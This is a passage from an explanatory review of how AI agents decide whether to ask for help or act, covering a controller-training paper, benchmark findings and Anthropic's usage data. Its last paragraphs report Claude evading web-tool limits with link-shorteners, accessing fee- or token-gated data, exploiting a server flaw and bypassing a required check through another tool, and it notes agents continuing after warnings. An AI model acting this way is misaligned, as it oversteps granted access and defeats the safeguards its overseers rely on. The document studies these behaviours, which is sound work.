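An agent often has other options besides asking and acting. In October 2026, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a small controller to choose among four: ask the user, search for information, take an action that the agent can undo, or take one that it can't. They copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, forced the agent to try each available option for one turn, and let it finish the task as usual. The score for each option was

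task success − λ · interaction cost − η · critical error

where a critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorization. This is close to the cost rule, with the value of each option estimated from trial runs. It needs an environment that a developer can copy, as the trial-run method of Maillard and colleagues does.

When the controller chose at nearly every step, the agent did worse than it did alone. Liu and colleagues therefore had the controller hand control back after picking the same option three times in a row. On new families of tasks, the agent's overall score then rose by 0.058 with a 4-billion-parameter model, 0.022 with an 8-billion one and 0.025 with a 14-billion one. The uncertainty ranges for the two smaller models include zero. Liu and colleagues also couldn't show that the learned choices beat a fixed schedule that intervened about as often.

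Critical errors became more frequent with the stopping rule in every evaluation that reported them separately. The weighting may be one reason. In the training settings the paper lists for one of its evaluations, λ and η are both 1, so an unauthorized irreversible action is penalized no more than failing the task. The training data were also noisy. When the researchers repeated the trial runs, the best option changed at 345 of 725 decision points.

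### How the tests relate to the theorems

None of these agents runs the algorithms from the theorems, so their low scores aren't evidence against those algorithms. The tests examine whether an agent has a signal that rises when it needs help and a rule that turns the signal into a question. The theory assumes both. An agent can have the signal and still fail to ask. In 74 percent of the failures in AgentAbstain scenarios where the problem appeared during the task, the agent had already received the warning sign from a tool and continued anyway. A better estimate of uncertainty might not have changed those runs.

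The theorems also bound how the number of queries grows over a long run, but these tests consist of separate tasks, so they can't show whether an agent asks less often as it gets to know its user. Each task runs in a simulation that researchers can reset, so if an agent deletes all the files, the damage doesn't carry over to the next task.

### Asking in everyday use

Data from real use come mostly from the companies that sell the agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, examines the use of its programming agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a blog post by the software company Cosmic, the agent asked in 16.4 percent of turns on the most complex tasks, and the user interrupted in 7.1 percent.

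The agent stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13 percent of cases and to get approval in 11 percent. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent of interruptions). Some of these interruptions may have answered questions that the agent should have asked.

Anthropic takes the extra questions on hard tasks as a sign of some calibration, but warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Nobody marked when the agent should have asked, so the precision and recall of its questions are unknown. Claude itself also classified the conversations.

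As users gain experience, they more often let the agent run without approving each action, from about 20 percent of sessions at first to more than 40 percent by their 750th session. They also interrupt it more often, from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent, so many of them are still watching. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible.

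Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude went ahead when it should have stopped. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around its web tool's limits. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

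A fee or a missing access token is an obvious reason to ask, but an agent in an automated test may have nobody to ask. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company says the cases it has found had minimal impact, but they don't show how often Claude reaches such a barrier and stops. In one AgentAbstain run, Claude Opus 4.7 similarly got around a required check by using another tool.
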